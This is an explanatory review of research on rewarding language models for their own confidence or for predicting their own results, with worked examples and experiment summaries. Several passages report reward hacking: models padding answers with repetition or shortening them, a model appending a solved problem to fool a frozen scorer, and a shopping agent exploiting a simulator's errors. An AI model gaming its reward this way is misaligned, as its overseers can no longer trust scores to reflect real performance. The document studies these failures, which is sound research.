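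Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used low entropy as the only reward in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. Their seven-billion-parameter models did about as well on most mathematics and programming tests as models trained with 60,000 labelled examples. The gains were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics to begin with. Lowering entropy further did not help a Qwen model on a task about individual people's values, where confidence is a poor guide to quality. They used results on a validation set to decide when to stop each training run, so their scores would not show any later decline.

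### What happens with longer training

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three confidence rewards on several base models. Most models improved for about 20 training steps, then declined and eventually fell below their starting level. Fine-tuned models, which were already more confident, gained little or nothing. A model that had already trained on a lot of mathematics kept improving.

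Much of the early gain came from learning to format answers correctly. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B gave 291 right answers on MATH500, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 steps it gave 289, all but one in the right format, so its score rose although it solved slightly fewer problems. By step 40, the number of right answers had clearly fallen. (The paper gives the total as 235, though its breakdown by format adds up to 261.) The models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a change of direction in reasoning. These words tend to come at points of high entropy, so a reward for low entropy discourages them.

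*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five such rewards, including one for giving the model's own most common answer. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 base model on about 17,000 problems. At first, rewarding the most common answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one, or better. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers tried many settings for each reward, and nearly all eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings they could find, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

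### Why confidence has to track correctness already

The reward for the most common answer shows why these methods work at first. Suppose a model gives three answers to a problem with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the most common answer earns a reward of 1. By the fine-tuning formula, with β = 1 and the current model in place of the base model, each round multiplies that answer's probability by e and rescales all three. Real training takes smaller steps, but repeating the full calculation gives:

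| Rounds of training | Most common answer | Second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 35% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |

The model's accuracy rises from 40% to 93% on problems where the most common answer is right, and falls from 35% to 4% where the second answer is right. If the most common answer is right on 70% of problems and the second answer on the rest, overall accuracy rises from 38.5% to 66%, although the model has learned nothing about which answers are right. If the most common answer is right on only 30% of problems, overall accuracy falls from 36.5% to 31%.

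He et al. prove that this reward makes the model settle on the answer it initially preferred, provided that the preferred answer doesn't change and each round makes it more probable. They extend the analysis to other confidence rewards, which also strengthen the model's existing preferences. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three, and on the other 22 the model became more confident in its initial answer.

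The calculation predicts that accuracy will level off rather than rise and then fall. But it treats each problem separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. He and colleagues suggest that a model can become confident about a few problems through small, local changes, but that becoming confident about many requires changes that affect everything it does. In their tests, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In one run with 32 problems, the model's most common answer was almost always wrong, yet the model still improved on other tests. Greater confidence can improve results on those tests if the model's most common answers to them are mostly right.

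How a model collapses depends on how the reward measures confidence. If the reward is the probability of the whole answer, short answers have an advantage. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.12, while for 200 such tokens it is less than one in a billion. Models trained with this reward wrote answers that were too short. If the reward is an average over tokens, a model can raise it by adding repetitive text. For example, if 100 tokens of reasoning have an average surprisal of 0.5 nats, adding 900 repeated tokens at 0.0025 nats each cuts the average to about 0.05. Models trained with averaged rewards started repeating themselves.

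The comparison with a dark room fits these experiments much better than it fits ordinary generation, because here the reward selects repetition for being predictable. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) reports a milder form of the problem in creative writing, where confidence rewards push models towards common phrases and formulaic text.

A model can also exploit the system that measures its confidence. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original model score the solutions. After about 100 steps, the model in training learned to add an already-solved second problem to the end of its answer. This raised its score, but its accuracy collapsed. The model in training did not learn to do this when the scoring model changed along with it.

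He and colleagues found that models reached higher accuracy when rewards were based on checking the answer than when they were rewarded for low entropy. The models solved puzzles in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, then checked their own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. A 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, likewise distinguishes methods that reward only certainty from those that combine entropy or confidence with a separate check of correctness, which can penalize a confident mistake.

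### Rewards for predicting one's own results

An agent can also earn a reward for correctly predicting what its actions will lead to. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, built an agent of this kind to design molecules. The agent, a language model, proposes a molecule and predicts its properties, such as how hard it would be to make. An evaluation program then calculates the properties and gives the molecule an overall score. The reward for each proposal is

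r = (1 − α) × score + α × accuracy of the prediction

where α is between 0 and 1, and an attempt with several proposals receives the reward of its best one.

The second term on its own would favour molecules whose properties are easy to predict. Suppose a familiar molecule has a score of 0.5 and the agent predicts it perfectly, while a new one has a score of 0.8 but a prediction accuracy of only 0.6. With α = 0.2, the reward is 0.76 for the new molecule and 0.60 for the familiar one. With α = 0.6, the familiar molecule gets the higher reward, 0.80 to 0.68. The score term counters the pull towards easy predictions only if α is small enough. It also helps that the agent's instructions forbid it to evaluate the same molecule twice, and that the program chooses which molecules to build on by their evaluated properties, not by how well the agent predicted them.

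When limited to 3,000 evaluations, the system found a best molecule that scored 4.385 on average, compared with 4.214 for the strongest competitor. Most of the benefit of prediction came from requiring the agent to predict, rather than from the reward. An untrained agent with the same tools reached 4.071 without making predictions and 4.329 when it had to predict each result before seeing it. Reinforcement learning added only 0.056, which is less than the variation between runs.

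The agent's prediction errors also fell during training. This could mean that it had learned more about chemistry, or that it had started to choose molecules that were easier to predict. To find out, researchers could have the agent predict the properties of a fixed set of molecules proposed by other programs. If its errors on those molecules didn't fall, it had probably started choosing easier molecules rather than learning more chemistry. Its own molecules were almost as diverse (0.476) as those of the agent that made no predictions (0.479), so their diversity gives no sign so far that it was choosing easier ones.

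In WMLLM, the evaluation program checks every prediction against the molecule's calculated properties. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, trained a shopping agent without such a check. In a simulated online store, a second language model predicted what each page would show and whether the agent had bought the right item, and the agent was rewarded for predicted success. Between training updates 30 and 75, purchases that the simulator counted as successes but that failed in the real test environment rose from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts.

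The agent was rewarded based on the simulator's predictions, so it learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. The researchers then continued training a later version of the agent two ways, changing only the source of the reward. After 30 more updates, the agent succeeded on 60% of test tasks if its rewards came from the real environment, and on 51% if they still came from the simulator.
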